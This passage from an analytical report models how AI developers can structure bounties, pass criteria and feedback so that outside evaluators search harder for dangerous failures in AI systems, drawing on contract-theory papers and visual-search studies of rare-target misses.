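| One | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 64% | 0.64 |
| Two | 8.75 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 16% | 0.56 |

Under the two-failure criterion, the prize is three and a half times as large, but the evaluator wins it only a quarter as often, so the expected payment falls from 1.6 to 1.4. The developer pays exactly what the work costs in both cases, so the lower payment means it gets less work.

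B can stand for money, the reputation an evaluator gains from stopping a dangerous release, or the satisfaction of having stopped it. Few developers would pay an evaluator extra for failing their system, and the offer would tempt the evaluator to exaggerate. If B is reputation or satisfaction, the developer can't raise it to suit the criterion. An evaluator who values a fail verdict at 5 would work 1.6 rounds if the criterion required one failure, and would not start if it required two.

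Stopping early matters most when the developer wants to know about every failure. Once the first failure found settles the verdict, the evaluator has no reason to look for the second, although the developer must fix both before trying again. A bounty of 2.5 per failure, paid whatever the verdict, would keep the evaluator working for both rounds at an expected cost of 2.

### Known and sealed criteria

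An evaluator that does not know the criterion cannot tell when the verdict is already settled or can no longer be reached. Suppose the developer fixes a criterion but keeps it secret until the end. The evaluator learns the result of each round and thinks one-failure and two-failure criteria are equally likely.

A failure found in the second round has an even chance of deciding the verdict, either as the second of two required or, if the first round found nothing, as the only one required. The second round is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.5 × B whatever happened in the first, and a prize of 5 keeps the evaluator working. Sealing the criterion removes both early stopping and giving up, because the evaluator always does both rounds. The developer pays 2 on average.

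This depends on the evaluator being truly unsure. If it is 90% confident that one failure is enough, a second find would change the verdict only one time in ten. The prize would have to be 25 to keep the evaluator working after a first find, and the developer would pay an average of 14.8 for two rounds of work that cost 2. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, find a similar trade-off when an employer hides a worker's progress from them. The worker puts in more effort but is more expensive to motivate. Their best scheme begins with a phase in which the worker gets no feedback and works non-stop, and ends with one in which the worker can see their progress and stops on reaching the required level.

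The developer could also reveal the criterion partway through. Ely and Szydlowski (2020), in *Moving the Goalposts*, study an employer who knows how hard a task is and a worker who does not. The employer first tells the worker enough to make them optimistic that the task is easy. If the task is hard, the employer says so only after the worker has done enough that finishing it is within reach. The worker then finishes a task they would never have started had they known how hard it was.

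The two-round example works the same way. With a prize of 5, an evaluator would not start if it knew it needed to find two failures. If it starts without knowing this, finds one failure and then learns that it needs another, it continues, because the second round is worth 2 and costs 1. The developer hasn't changed the criterion, but the evaluator would have reason to suspect a change unless someone could prove what the sealed file had contained all along.

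Sealing the criterion can also stop an evaluator from concentrating on whatever is easiest. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier and is tempted to neglect the other. If the employer hides which task will earn more, the worker has a reason to divide their effort. An evaluator with good software for testing cyberattacks might likewise spend all its time on them if it knew that a failure in any area counted equally. But secrecy also exposes the worker to more risk. Ederer and colleagues find settings where secrecy is still the better choice, but a small organisation that cannot afford to lose a prize might ask for more money or turn down the work.

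Keeping the criterion secret has another drawback when the evaluator cares about the outcome, because the evaluator doesn't know which failures the developer has promised to act on. If it suspects that the criterion is very lax, it may search no harder than it would for a developer that had promised nothing.

### When each effect wins

The two-round example also extends to a developer that has made no commitment. Suppose each failure has an independent 50% chance of persuading this developer to hold the system back, and the evaluator learns only at the end whether the developer was persuaded. The table gives the expected number of rounds for evaluators with different stakes in a fail verdict. Under the sealed criterion, the evaluator again thinks the required number of failures is equally likely to be one or two.

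| Value of a fail verdict to the evaluator (B) | No commitment | Known, one failure | Known, two failures | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2 |

Committing to a known one-failure criterion makes an evaluator with a modest stake B work harder. At B = 4, the evaluator works only if it knows that a single failure is enough, because otherwise the developer might dismiss what it finds. At B = 7, the commitment makes no difference. At B = 12, it lowers effort, because the evaluator can stop after the first failure instead of collecting more to persuade a doubtful developer.

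In this example, the two-failure criterion never produces more work than no commitment, and at B = 7 it ends the search. A developer that commits to a lax criterion may therefore get less effort than one that makes no commitment. The sealed criterion does well when the evaluator has a large stake, but at B = 4 it produces no work.

These numbers depend on there being an even chance that the developer acts on a single find without a commitment. If that chance were lower, the one-failure criterion would help evaluators with larger stakes too. If the developer almost always acted on a single find, commitment would add little. With longer searches, evaluators could also save more time by stopping at the first find.

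The developer usually can't observe B, so it doesn't know which row of the table applies. It can reduce the risk of early stopping by adding a bounty for failures found after the verdict is settled. In the example, a bounty of 2.5 for a second failure would raise the search under the one-failure criterion from 1.6 rounds to 2 at B = 4, 7 or 12, and cost the developer only 0.4 on average.

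## What happens when evaluators are told how they are doing?

In the two-round example, the evaluator learned after each round whether it had found a failure that counted. Real evaluators may have to wait longer to find out. For example, one might see the system do something alarming in the first week and not learn until the end of the evaluation whether the developer accepts it as a failure under the pass criterion.

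An evaluator might learn other things besides whether findings count. The developer could share results from its own tests or from other evaluators. After the report, an incident or a later test may also reveal whether the system was safe.

All four kinds of feedback can affect motivation, because they change what the evaluator expects to gain from another day's work. They can also improve the evaluator's skill by showing it where to look or what it is doing wrong, which raises the finding rate λ in the search model. The theory deals almost entirely with motivation and assumes that feedback cannot change the finding rate, so it tends to overstate the benefits of giving no feedback to an evaluator that learns from it.

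### Whether a finding counts

Suppose the evaluator knows how many failures the criterion requires, but learns only after both rounds whether anything it found qualifies. As before, each round costs 1 and has a 0.4 chance of producing a qualifying failure, and the evaluator gets a prize B if the system fails.

If one failure is enough to win the prize, the second round matters only when the first finds no failure, which happens 60% of the time. The second round then adds a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 chance of winning, so B must be at least 4.17 to make it worth doing. If the criterion requires two failures, the evaluator has to work both rounds for a 0.16 chance of winning, so B must be at least 12.5 for both rounds to be worth doing.

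| Failures required | Feedback between rounds | Smallest prize for this much work | Expected rounds | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One | No | 4.17 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Two | Yes | 8.75 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Two | No | 12.5 | 2 | 2 |

By not telling the evaluator how it is doing, the developer can get two full rounds of work under either criterion. When two failures are necessary, the developer pays only what the extra work costs the evaluator, because an evaluator that rests for a round cannot win. When one failure is enough, the developer pays 2.67 for work that costs the evaluator 2. The evaluator could rest in the first round, work only in the second and still have a 0.4 chance of winning, so a prize large enough to make the second round worthwhile also makes resting in the first attractive.

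This assumes that the developer can raise the prize. If B is instead the evaluator's reputation or its concern about dangerous systems, withholding feedback can reduce effort. Under a one-failure criterion, an evaluator with a stake of 4 works 1.6 rounds on average with feedback but only one without it, because a second round is then worth 0.96 and costs 1. An evaluator with a stake of 12 starts work under a two-failure criterion only if it gets feedback. At a stake of 7 under the one-failure criterion, however, withholding feedback raises the average from 1.6 rounds to 2.

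Feedback can also make the evaluator better at finding failures. Under the one-failure criterion, an evaluator finds 0.8 failures on average without feedback and 0.64 with it. To close that gap, feedback after a first round that finds no failures would have to raise the chance of success in the second from 0.4 to 0.67, which is a large improvement to expect. With the earlier bounty of 2.5 per failure, feedback doesn't reduce the evaluator's effort, so any improvement in skill is a gain, and the developer pays less than it would without feedback.

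### Why silence should come first

Ely and colleagues derive their scheme, in which the employer says nothing at first and later discloses everything, from a model of a worker who can succeed at most once. Only the employer sees the success. The worker can pause unnoticed, and the employer wants as much work as possible for its money. The success has no value except as evidence of work. The chance of success may stay constant or fall as the worker continues, so the model covers a search that becomes less promising over time.

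Adding a third round to the example shows why the order matters. One failure is enough for a fail verdict, and the developer can vary the prize according to the round in which the first qualifying failure is found. It pays at the end so that the payment doesn't reveal whether a qualifying failure has been found. The developer uses the smallest prizes that keep the evaluator working.

| When the evaluator gets feedback | Expected rounds | Expected payment | Evaluator's average profit |
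|---|---|---|---|
| After rounds 1 and 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 |
| After round 1 only | 2.20 | 2.87 | 0.67 |
| After round 2 only | 2.36 | 3.03 | 0.67 |
| Not until the end | 3.00 | 5.44 | 2.44 |

One round of silence gives the evaluator the same profit whenever it comes, but the developer gets more work if the silence comes first. If the developer gives feedback after the first round and then goes silent, it needs prizes of 4.17 in rounds two and three. It must also raise the first prize from 2.5 to 3.17, because the larger later prizes tempt the evaluator to rest in round one and work later. With silence at the start, the first two prizes are 4.17 and the last stays at 2.5. Ely and colleagues call this effect backward compounding, in which a larger prize late in the contract requires a larger prize in every earlier round, and early silence leaves fewer earlier prizes to raise.

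Even early silence is worthwhile only if the employer values the work more than twice as much as the worker dislikes doing it. In the three-round example the threshold is higher, at about 2.7 times, because the rounds are large. If the employer also values the success itself, as a developer that wants to know about failures would, the silent phase stays the same length and the open phase gets longer.

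In one of the paper's extensions, the worker sometimes recognises a success without the employer's help. AI evaluators would often be in this position because they see the system's behaviour and may have a copy of the criterion. The employer can then offer a smaller prize in the silent phase, but the worker stops sooner and the employer is worse off overall. In the two-round example, an evaluator that recognises half of its qualifying finds needs a prize of 3.33 and works 1.8 rounds on average.

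Ely and colleagues also show that the extra cost of silence comes from pauses the employer can't detect. If every pause had to be permanent, the employer could stay silent throughout and pay no more than the work costs. In the two-round example, it would offer 2.5 for a failure in the first round and 4.17 in the second, and pay 2 on average. A developer could try to approximate this by ending an evaluator's access after a day without a login, though an evaluator can log in without doing much.

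When the worker can succeed repeatedly and the employer can reward each success, full disclosure is best, with the same payment for each success. In the example, that payment is the bounty of 2.5 per failure. But if monitoring for successes costs more than the work itself, Ely and colleagues find that the employer does better with a series of short silent periods. It pays for at most one success in each period and stops monitoring once it has seen one. A developer's comparable expense is reproducing and judging what the evaluator reports. The developer pays for this only when there is something to check, whereas the employer in the paper pays for every moment of monitoring. In the two-round example, silence and a single prize would save money only if checking one finding cost more than about four rounds of searching.

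The evidence from actual workplaces is thin. Ely and colleagues cite a 1993 study of professional firms in which David Maister observed that partners often hide performance information from junior staff to prolong their trial period. Maister thought this discouraged strong performers and advised against it.

*Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* finds that workers are more expensive to motivate when they don't know whether they have already succeeded, but *Vague by Design* (2021) finds that they are cheaper to motivate on average when they don't know how well they suit the job. Suppose half of all evaluators have a 0.6 chance of finding a failure in a round and half have a 0.2 chance. A bounty of 2.5 is enough to motivate them all if none of them knows which group they belong to, but the weaker ones need 5 if they know. A developer that offers everyone the same bounty and wants them all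 to work would pay twice as much per round if they know. Workers can also infer their ability from their results, so *Vague by Design* concludes that the employer should tie pay to a noisy measure of performance instead of performance itself.

### The developer's own test results

A developer has usually tested its system before an outside evaluator arrives, and its results can change the evaluator's starting belief.

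In the earlier example, an evaluator that puts the chance of a failure at 0.5 searches for up to 13.9 days. Suppose the developer's results are equally likely to be reassuring, which lowers the chance to 0.3, or worrying, which raises it to 0.7. If the developer shares the results, the evaluator searches for up to 5.4 days when they are reassuring and up to 22.3 days when they are worrying. The average limit is still 13.9 days, but the evaluator now spends more of its time on the systems that are more likely to contain a failure.

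The news shortens the evaluator's search without making it miss more failures. With or without the news, it misses a failure in 125 of every 1,000 systems. But its average search time, including searches that end early because it finds a failure, falls from 10.7 days to 9.0 because it wastes less time on safe systems. The evaluator keeps the saving unless the developer lowers the bounty.

The average search limit stays at 13.9 days only because the evaluator's belief starts at 0.5 and the news is equally strong in both directions. The limit depends on the logarithm of the odds, which changes faster near 0 and 1 than in the middle. If the belief starts at 0.3 and the news moves it to 0.2 or 0.4, the average limit falls from 5.4 days to 4.9. If it starts at 0.7 and moves to 0.5 or 0.9, the average rises from 22.3 days to about 24.8. News strong enough to push the belief well below the stopping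 belief also changes the average, because the limit can't fall below zero days.

Short access periods matter more in practice. An evaluator with only ten days still stops searching after 5.4 days if the news is reassuring, but it can't search beyond ten if the news is worrying. Sharing the results then raises the number of systems with a missed failure from 184 to 216 per 1,000. A developer that wants to share its test results therefore has to be willing to extend access when the results look bad.

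Developers can also choose to share only good news. An evaluator that knows the developer has run tests would take silence as a warning and search for 22.3 days. An evaluator that doesn't know would search for the usual 13.9 days and miss failures in 175 of every 1,000 systems instead of 125. OpenAI's assurance to METR that their results did not conflict was useful only to the extent that OpenAI would have disclosed a conflict.

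Test results could also improve the evaluator's skill, particularly if they include the attacks that nearly worked. If such details doubled the finding rate, the evaluator would miss one flawed system in nine instead of one in four, as in the earlier comparison of weak and skilled evaluators. Telling the evaluator only that the tests went well changes its belief but doesn't help it find flaws. Sharing details carries a different risk, because an evaluator that builds on the developer's tests may miss the same flaws those tests missed.

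### When to release the news

A developer could also wait before sharing what it knows. In *Moving the Goalposts*, the employer waits until the worker is close to finishing a task before revealing that it is hard. Ely and colleagues point out that this scheme relies on the employer being able to see whether the worker is working. An evaluator whose effort is hidden could rest until the announcement and would have made no progress by then.

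*Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021) studies an employer who knows how valuable a task will be to the worker. One example is a laboratory head who knows better than a junior researcher how much credit a project will bring. In the model, both sides see when the task is complete, and a worker who stops cannot resume. A developer is in a similar position to the employer if it knows how seriously it will take a certain kind of failure and the evaluator doesn't.

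If the worker learns nothing about the reward from the passage of time, revealing information gradually helps only when the employer is less patient than the worker. An impatient employer, which might describe a developer in a hurry to release, does best by saying nothing for as long as the worker will tolerate it and then revealing everything. If more rewarding tasks also tend to finish sooner, each day without success makes the worker more pessimistic, and later disclosure always helps. The employer can persuade the worker to begin, then reveal the truth just as the worker is about to give up. A patient employer does better still by revealing the full truth at a random time, with the rate of disclosure set to keep the worker's pessimism from growing.

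Evaluators in the search model also become more pessimistic about finding a failure over time, so the same idea looks promising there. Suppose the developer holds back its test results until day 13.9, when the evaluator is about to stop. If the results are reassuring, the evaluator stops as planned. If they are worrying, its belief that there is a failure to find rises from 0.2 to 0.37, and it searches until day 22.3. An evaluator that worked throughout would miss failures in 75 of every 1,000 systems, compared with 125 if it had the results at the start.

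But the evaluator would earn more by resting for 13.9 days and searching once it has the news, about $9,800 on average compared with $8,800 for working throughout. The developer would lose two weeks and get none of the benefit. The worker in Liu's model cannot do this because stopping is permanent. A firm deadline would make waiting less attractive, and real people may not wait even without one. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* found that people bought more information now when they were promised free information later.

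### What other evaluators have found

When several evaluators test the same system, the developer can announce each failure as soon as one of them finds it, or keep it secret until everyone has finished. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies this choice in a contest for an innovation that may be impossible, just as an evaluator may be looking for a failure that doesn't exist. The organiser has a fixed prize and wants to maximise the chance of at least one success.

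A contest that hides successes and shares the prize often works better than one that announces the first success immediately and gives that contestant the whole prize. Halac and colleagues use Netflix in their slides as the example of an organiser choosing between such designs. They prove that making only one of the two changes is worse than making neither. Either change alone seems to weaken the incentive to win, because contestants would have to share the prize or wonder whether someone had already won it.

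Suppose two evaluators compete for $50,000, with the other numbers as in the 13.9-day example. The first to find something gets the full amount, and the developer announces any find. Until there is an announcement, each evaluator knows that neither has found anything. Their belief that there is something to find falls twice as fast as it would with one person searching, so each stops after 6.9 days.

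Now suppose the developer hides all finds until the end and splits the prize if both evaluators succeed. Let x be the chance that an evaluator searching for T days misses an existing failure, so x = e^(−λT). An evaluator that has found nothing after T days knows only about its own search, so it puts the chance that a failure exists at x / (1 + x). If it finds the failure, it gets the full $50,000 if its rival has missed it, which has probability x, and half otherwise, for an average of $25,000 × (1 + x). Multiplying this average by the chance that a failure exists and the finding rate of 0.1 gives expected earnings of $2,500 × x for the next day. These equal the day's $1,000 cost when x is 0.4, which is after 9.2 days.

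| Contest rule | Search limit for each evaluator (days) | Share of flawed systems that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| First finder takes all, finds public | 6.9 | 25% |
| First finder takes all, finds hidden | 5.8 | 31% |
| Finders share, finds hidden | 9.2 | 16% |

When finds are kept secret, evaluators don't get the discouraging news that their rival has found nothing. But if the first finder takes the whole prize, they worry that the rival has already won it, and they stop earlier than in the public contest. Sharing the prize reduces that worry, because a late finder still gets half. Sharing doesn't help when finds are public, because announcing that a failure exists encourages the rival to go after the other half, which leaves less for the first finder.

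Evaluators find more failures in the hidden shared contest for the same prize, but they bear much of the cost of the improvement. Together they work about 15 days on average instead of 11, and their combined profit falls from about $8,100 to $5,800.

*Optimal feedback in contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2023) considers an organiser who can judge effort only by whether each contestant has succeeded. Contestants always know whether they themselves have succeeded. The contest runs in cycles of fixed length, and at the end of a cycle, everyone who has succeeded shares the prize equally. If nobody has, the organiser announces this and starts a new cycle.

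The announcement encourages contestants who feared that a rival had already succeeded, but it would discourage evaluators who aren't sure there is anything to find. In the hidden shared contest, announcing on day 9.2 that neither evaluator had found a failure would lower their estimate of the chance that one exists to 0.14, and neither would begin a second cycle. Whether to tell evaluators that searches have found nothing therefore depends on whether they doubt that failures exist or only that they can still win.

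Developers may also hire evaluators one after another. Suppose the first searches for 13.9 days and finds nothing. If the developer tells the second evaluator, it starts with a belief of 0.2 that the system is flawed, and another $50,000 bounty gives it no reason to search. If the developer says nothing, the second evaluator also searches for 13.9 days, and together the two miss one flawed system in sixteen. But the second evaluator loses about $5,100 on average, because the system is less likely to be flawed than it believes. If evaluators realised that the developer hired them only after a clean report, they would lower their starting belief, and the advantage of saying nothing would disappear.

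### The truth after the report

Later events can show that a clean report was wrong, but they come too late to change the search. They can therefore affect the evaluator's motivation only if the evaluator expects them.

Suppose an evaluator on a flat fee expects to lose $100,000 in future work if someone later discovers a failure it missed. If the chance of discovery is 50%, finding the failure now saves it $50,000 on average, and it searches for up to 13.9 days, as it would for a bounty of that size. If the chance is 20%, the average saving is $20,000, and an evaluator that starts at 0.5 doesn't search.

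The loss also depends on what people infer from a miss. The developer in the earlier example thought a thorough search (d = 0.75) and no search were equally likely. If a missed failure is later discovered, the probability that there was no search rises to 0.8. If the system proves safe, the probability stays at 0.5, because the evaluator would have issued the same correct report either way. An evaluator that works mostly on safe systems can therefore be careless for a long time before its record shows it.

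More accurate information about past work doesn't always make people work harder. In *Information Design and Career Concerns*, Rodina derives conditions under which it strengthens the incentive to build a reputation. A key factor is how effort changes what performance reveals about ability. For example, if the only missed failures that came to light were ones hardly anyone could have found, publishing them would do little to encourage careful searching.

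Feedback can improve an evaluator's skill. An evaluator can learn to look for a failure it missed, but only if someone tells it what the failure was and how it was discovered. Until then, it can't tell which of its clean reports were correct and which missed a problem.

### What silence costs

When evaluators don't know what others have found, they duplicate work. In the hidden shared contest, the two evaluators spend a combined average of 12 days on each flawed system, 3.6 of them after one has already found the failure. The loss is greater if the system has other failures, because an evaluator that knew about the first could be looking for the rest. *Contests for Experimentation* largely leaves this out, because its organiser has no use for a second success.

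Evaluators may also rediscover failures that the developer already knows about. Suppose a system has four failures that are equally easy to find, and the developer knows about three. Without a list of the known failures, the evaluator's first find has a one in four chance of being new. If the contract pays only for new failures, the bounty would have to be four times as large to make that first find worth as much on average as it would be with the list.

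Withholding feedback also limits learning, though by how much is harder to estimate. This conflicts with the advice to withhold feedback in the early rounds, because an evaluator has the most time to use what it learns when feedback comes early. Even a small improvement in skill can outweigh the advantage of waiting. In the three-round example, suppose feedback raises the chance of finding a failure in each later round from 0.4 to at least 0.48. The evaluator then finds more failures with feedback after round one than with feedback after round two, even though it works fewer rounds.

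A developer could give evaluators a list of known failures at the start and help them fix a broken test, but wait until the end to say whether their own findings are enough for a fail verdict. This would avoid much of the wasted work without letting evaluators stop as soon as the verdict is settled. Withholding that information would be harder if the developer repairs failures during the evaluation, because an evaluator that notices an attack has stopped working can guess that its finding counted.

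## What has been measured when people search for faults they may not find?

In the models so far, the searcher keeps track of the odds and stops when another day of searching is no longer worthwhile. Psychologists have measured how people actually search, mostly with luggage X-rays, medical scans and pictures full of letters or objects. Participants look through many images for a target that is usually absent. The experimenter knows where every target is and counts the ones participants miss.

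Each of these searches takes seconds, while an AI evaluation takes days. They are probably most similar to the part of an evaluation in which someone reads thousands of a system's answers, looking for the few that are dangerous or strange. The experiments are less informative about how people invent new attacks.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people search for a little less time after each correct "no target" answer, until they stop before they would have found the target.

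The search model also predicts less searching when a failure is unlikely, but with a much sharper drop than these experiments show. In the earlier example, an evaluator that put the chance of a failure at 2% would need a $500,000 bounty to start searching. Participants in these experiments often get only an hourly rate or course credit, yet they still find most of the rare targets. They must care about something besides the money, as unpaid evaluators do.

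A "no target" answer is also weaker evidence when targets are rare. By the earlier formula for a clean report, that answer from a search that misses 7% of targets lowers the chance that a target is present from 50% to about 6.5%, a factor of nearly eight. From a search that misses 30%, it lowers the chance from 1% to 0.3%, a factor of just over three. The second picture is still much less likely to contain a target, but mostly because it was unlikely to contain one before anyone looked.

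Players of the game Airport Scanner search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty kinds of item appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time. Players may have missed some of the rarest items because they didn't know what they looked like. If the pattern holds for AI evaluators, an evaluator that regularly finds failures such as help with cyberattacks could still overlook a kind of failure it has almost never seen.

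The best evidence from professionals at work comes from a breast cancer screening service. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. The setting also differed, since radiologists in the later session knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers. Even so, the result suggests that the effect isn't just due to bored students.

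Some studies find no such effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed more of the rarer lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, cite a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect on readers' accuracy. They note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment judged 1,400 pictures at under three seconds each. An evaluator's pace is closer to the participants' when skimming answers and to the radiologists' when studying a few long conversations.

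### Quitting too soon and hesitating to say yes

*Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) lists three ways that rarity might lead a searcher to miss a target: quitting before reaching it, looking straight at it but deciding that it isn't a target, and pressing the wrong key.

Researchers describe the decision with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The decision criterion (unrelated to a pass criterion) is how much evidence the person wants before saying "yes". Suppose pictures without a target give an impression with an average strength of 0, and pictures with a target give an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who says "yes" above 1 misses 16% of targets and raises a false alarm on 16% of pictures without one. Someone with the same sensitivity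 but a stricter criterion, who says "yes" only above 1.5, misses 31% and raises false alarms on 7%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1–30% of images to one with targets in 40–60%. Rarity moved the decision criterion towards "no" by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). It had no reliable effect on sensitivity (difference 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also couldn't get the necessary data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

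These figures come from people's answers, so they cannot fully separate reluctance to report a target from giving up the search early. Someone who gives up early examines fewer objects, so they find fewer targets and have fewer chances of a false alarm, much like someone with a stricter decision criterion.

Eye movements and response times give more direct evidence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, which suggests that they quit sooner. But how much quitting contributes to missed targets seems to depend on the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* concludes that quitting is not why people miss more targets in dynamic search when targets are rare.

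Fleck and Mitroff tested the wrong-key explanation with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without that key missed 10% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when a fiftieth did. Those who had it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many people had evidently noticed the target just after answering "no". The rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but a group of ten is too small to rule out a rise. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct themselves does not remove the effect in harder searches. Letting an evaluator who is sorting a system's answers go back and change a judgment would still be an easy precaution.

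Making people search for longer has been a disappointing remedy. In one version of a 2007 follow-up to their first experiment, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and others gave people a "speeding ticket" for answering too fast. They slowed down but still missed many of the rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that some may have waited before starting to look. If so, a contract that sets a minimum number of hours for an AI evaluation could fail in the same way.

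The distinction between quitting and hesitating matters to a developer because they have different remedies. An evaluator that quits too soon needs a reason to continue, such as a larger bounty. One that sees odd behaviour but decides it isn't worth reporting may need clearer instructions or a lower threshold for reporting. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, which are a serious burden in a hospital or an airport. A developer can often check them with little effort, but not when the dispute is over interpretation, such as whether an answer was deceptive or merely wrong.

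### When feedback makes people miss more

The theory of feedback in the previous section was about motivation. Visual search experiments suggest that feedback also teaches people how rare the targets are.

Caruso and colleagues compared experiments in which people learned after every image whether they were right with experiments that gave no feedback. The shift towards "no" was about one standard deviation larger with feedback, though the estimate is imprecise (interval 0.1 to 1.9). When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably makes people more willing to answer "no" again. Summaries after each block of images had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

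That comparison is across studies that may also differ in other ways. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments that varied feedback directly. In one, people watching for road hazards were more likely to miss them when they were rare, but only if they received feedback. In another, novices and experts looked for cancerous cells among healthy white blood cells. Rarity made both groups more reluctant to say "yes" when they received feedback, but had no significant effect otherwise. A face-matching experiment also found the effect only with feedback.

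When people classify things one at a time without feedback, they can instead widen a category to include milder cases as examples of it become rarer. An evaluator who seldom sees serious deception and never hears how their reports were judged might start to count evasive answers as deceptive. Feedback prevents this widening but can lead people to narrow the category.

Feedback that repeatedly confirms clean reports were correct would be risky for an AI evaluator. The evaluator would learn, accurately, that most systems pass, and might then look less closely or dismiss more of what it sees. None of these studies involved a search lasting weeks, so the size of the effect in such searches is unknown. A developer could reduce the risk by emphasizing missed faults in its feedback.

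### Feedback that makes people miss less

*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors* tested seven remedies, including having two people search together and slowing people down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

That remedy was a short burst of frequent targets. In the experiment Chen and Howe describe, participants searched X-ray images of luggage, beginning with 300 practice images, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, 2% of which contained a target. The experimenters interspersed these with ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. People then missed targets no more often in the 2% images than in the bursts. Their sensitivity hardly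 changed, so they had mainly become more willing to say "yes".

Two later studies, one with people who screen cells for cervical cancer and one with airport baggage screeners, found that bursts also improved sensitivity, so professionals may gain more than volunteers do. But the benefit fades within a few dozen images, and sustaining it takes many known targets. In the luggage experiment, the bursts contained 200 targets and the ordinary images only 20. An organisation could perhaps assemble 200 dangerous answers for a reviewer to find among a system's ordinary ones, but building 200 separate faults into an AI system would be far more work.

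The frequent targets also have to resemble the rare ones. People found more of the rare tools when another kind of tool appeared often, but water bottles in 44% of the images did not help them find guns in 1%. Frequently finding rude answers would presumably not prepare an evaluator to notice sabotage.

Chen and Howe tested a steadier version of the idea. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read every image and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether one reader per image would do as well if the time saved were spent on extra images that always contained a target, with feedback only on those. They told participants about the extra images because hiding them from professional radiologists would not work for long.

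In the first experiment, 14 people searched for a faint letter T that appeared in 4% of the test images. The extra images raised the overall rate of targets to 44%. People then searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before answering "absent", up from 13.5. They probably both found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms, and the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. A second experiment with images more like tumours gave much the same result.

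Planted targets and feedback made people search almost 70% longer, without a clear gain in how well they distinguished targets from other things. The comparison put the method at a disadvantage, because it set one reader with planted targets against two readers without them. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat search time as a measure of success.

False feedback has a similar effect to the bursts. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Schwark and others, who told participants that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. The participants became readier to say "yes" and found more of the rare targets. In a later experiment with mammograms, exaggerated reports of misses after each block of images made people say "yes" too readily. A developer could hardly use this method on an outside evaluator, because it would mean lying to the organisation whose honesty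 it relies on. An evaluator that found out would have reason to doubt everything else the developer told it. But the experiments suggest that true stories of missed failures might keep evaluators alert.

Motivation and rewards also make some difference. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people who care about the task for its own sake are less affected by the rarity of targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, although how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. This somewhat supports offering larger bounties for rare failures, but the participants knew what they were looking for and what it was worth, and evaluators often know neither.

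### Stopping after the first find

In the two-round example, the evaluator stopped as soon as it found one failure, because it needed only one for a fail verdict. Radiologists have long worried about a similar problem called satisfaction of search, in which a reader who finds one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another in the same image. The name suggests that the reader is content with the first find and stops looking.

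Early laboratory studies found that adding an artificial nodule to a chest X-ray made radiologists worse at detecting the other abnormalities in it. Not every later test has found this effect. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report the other abnormalities, but it did not reduce their accuracy in detecting them or shorten the time they spent looking.

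So the name may be misleading, at least for radiologists who work with modern images. They kept searching after finding one abnormality, but wanted stronger evidence before reporting a second. If AI evaluators behave the same way, paying them to continue after the first failure would solve only part of the problem. The developer would also have to ask for weaker findings that the evaluator might otherwise leave out because the report already contains a serious one.

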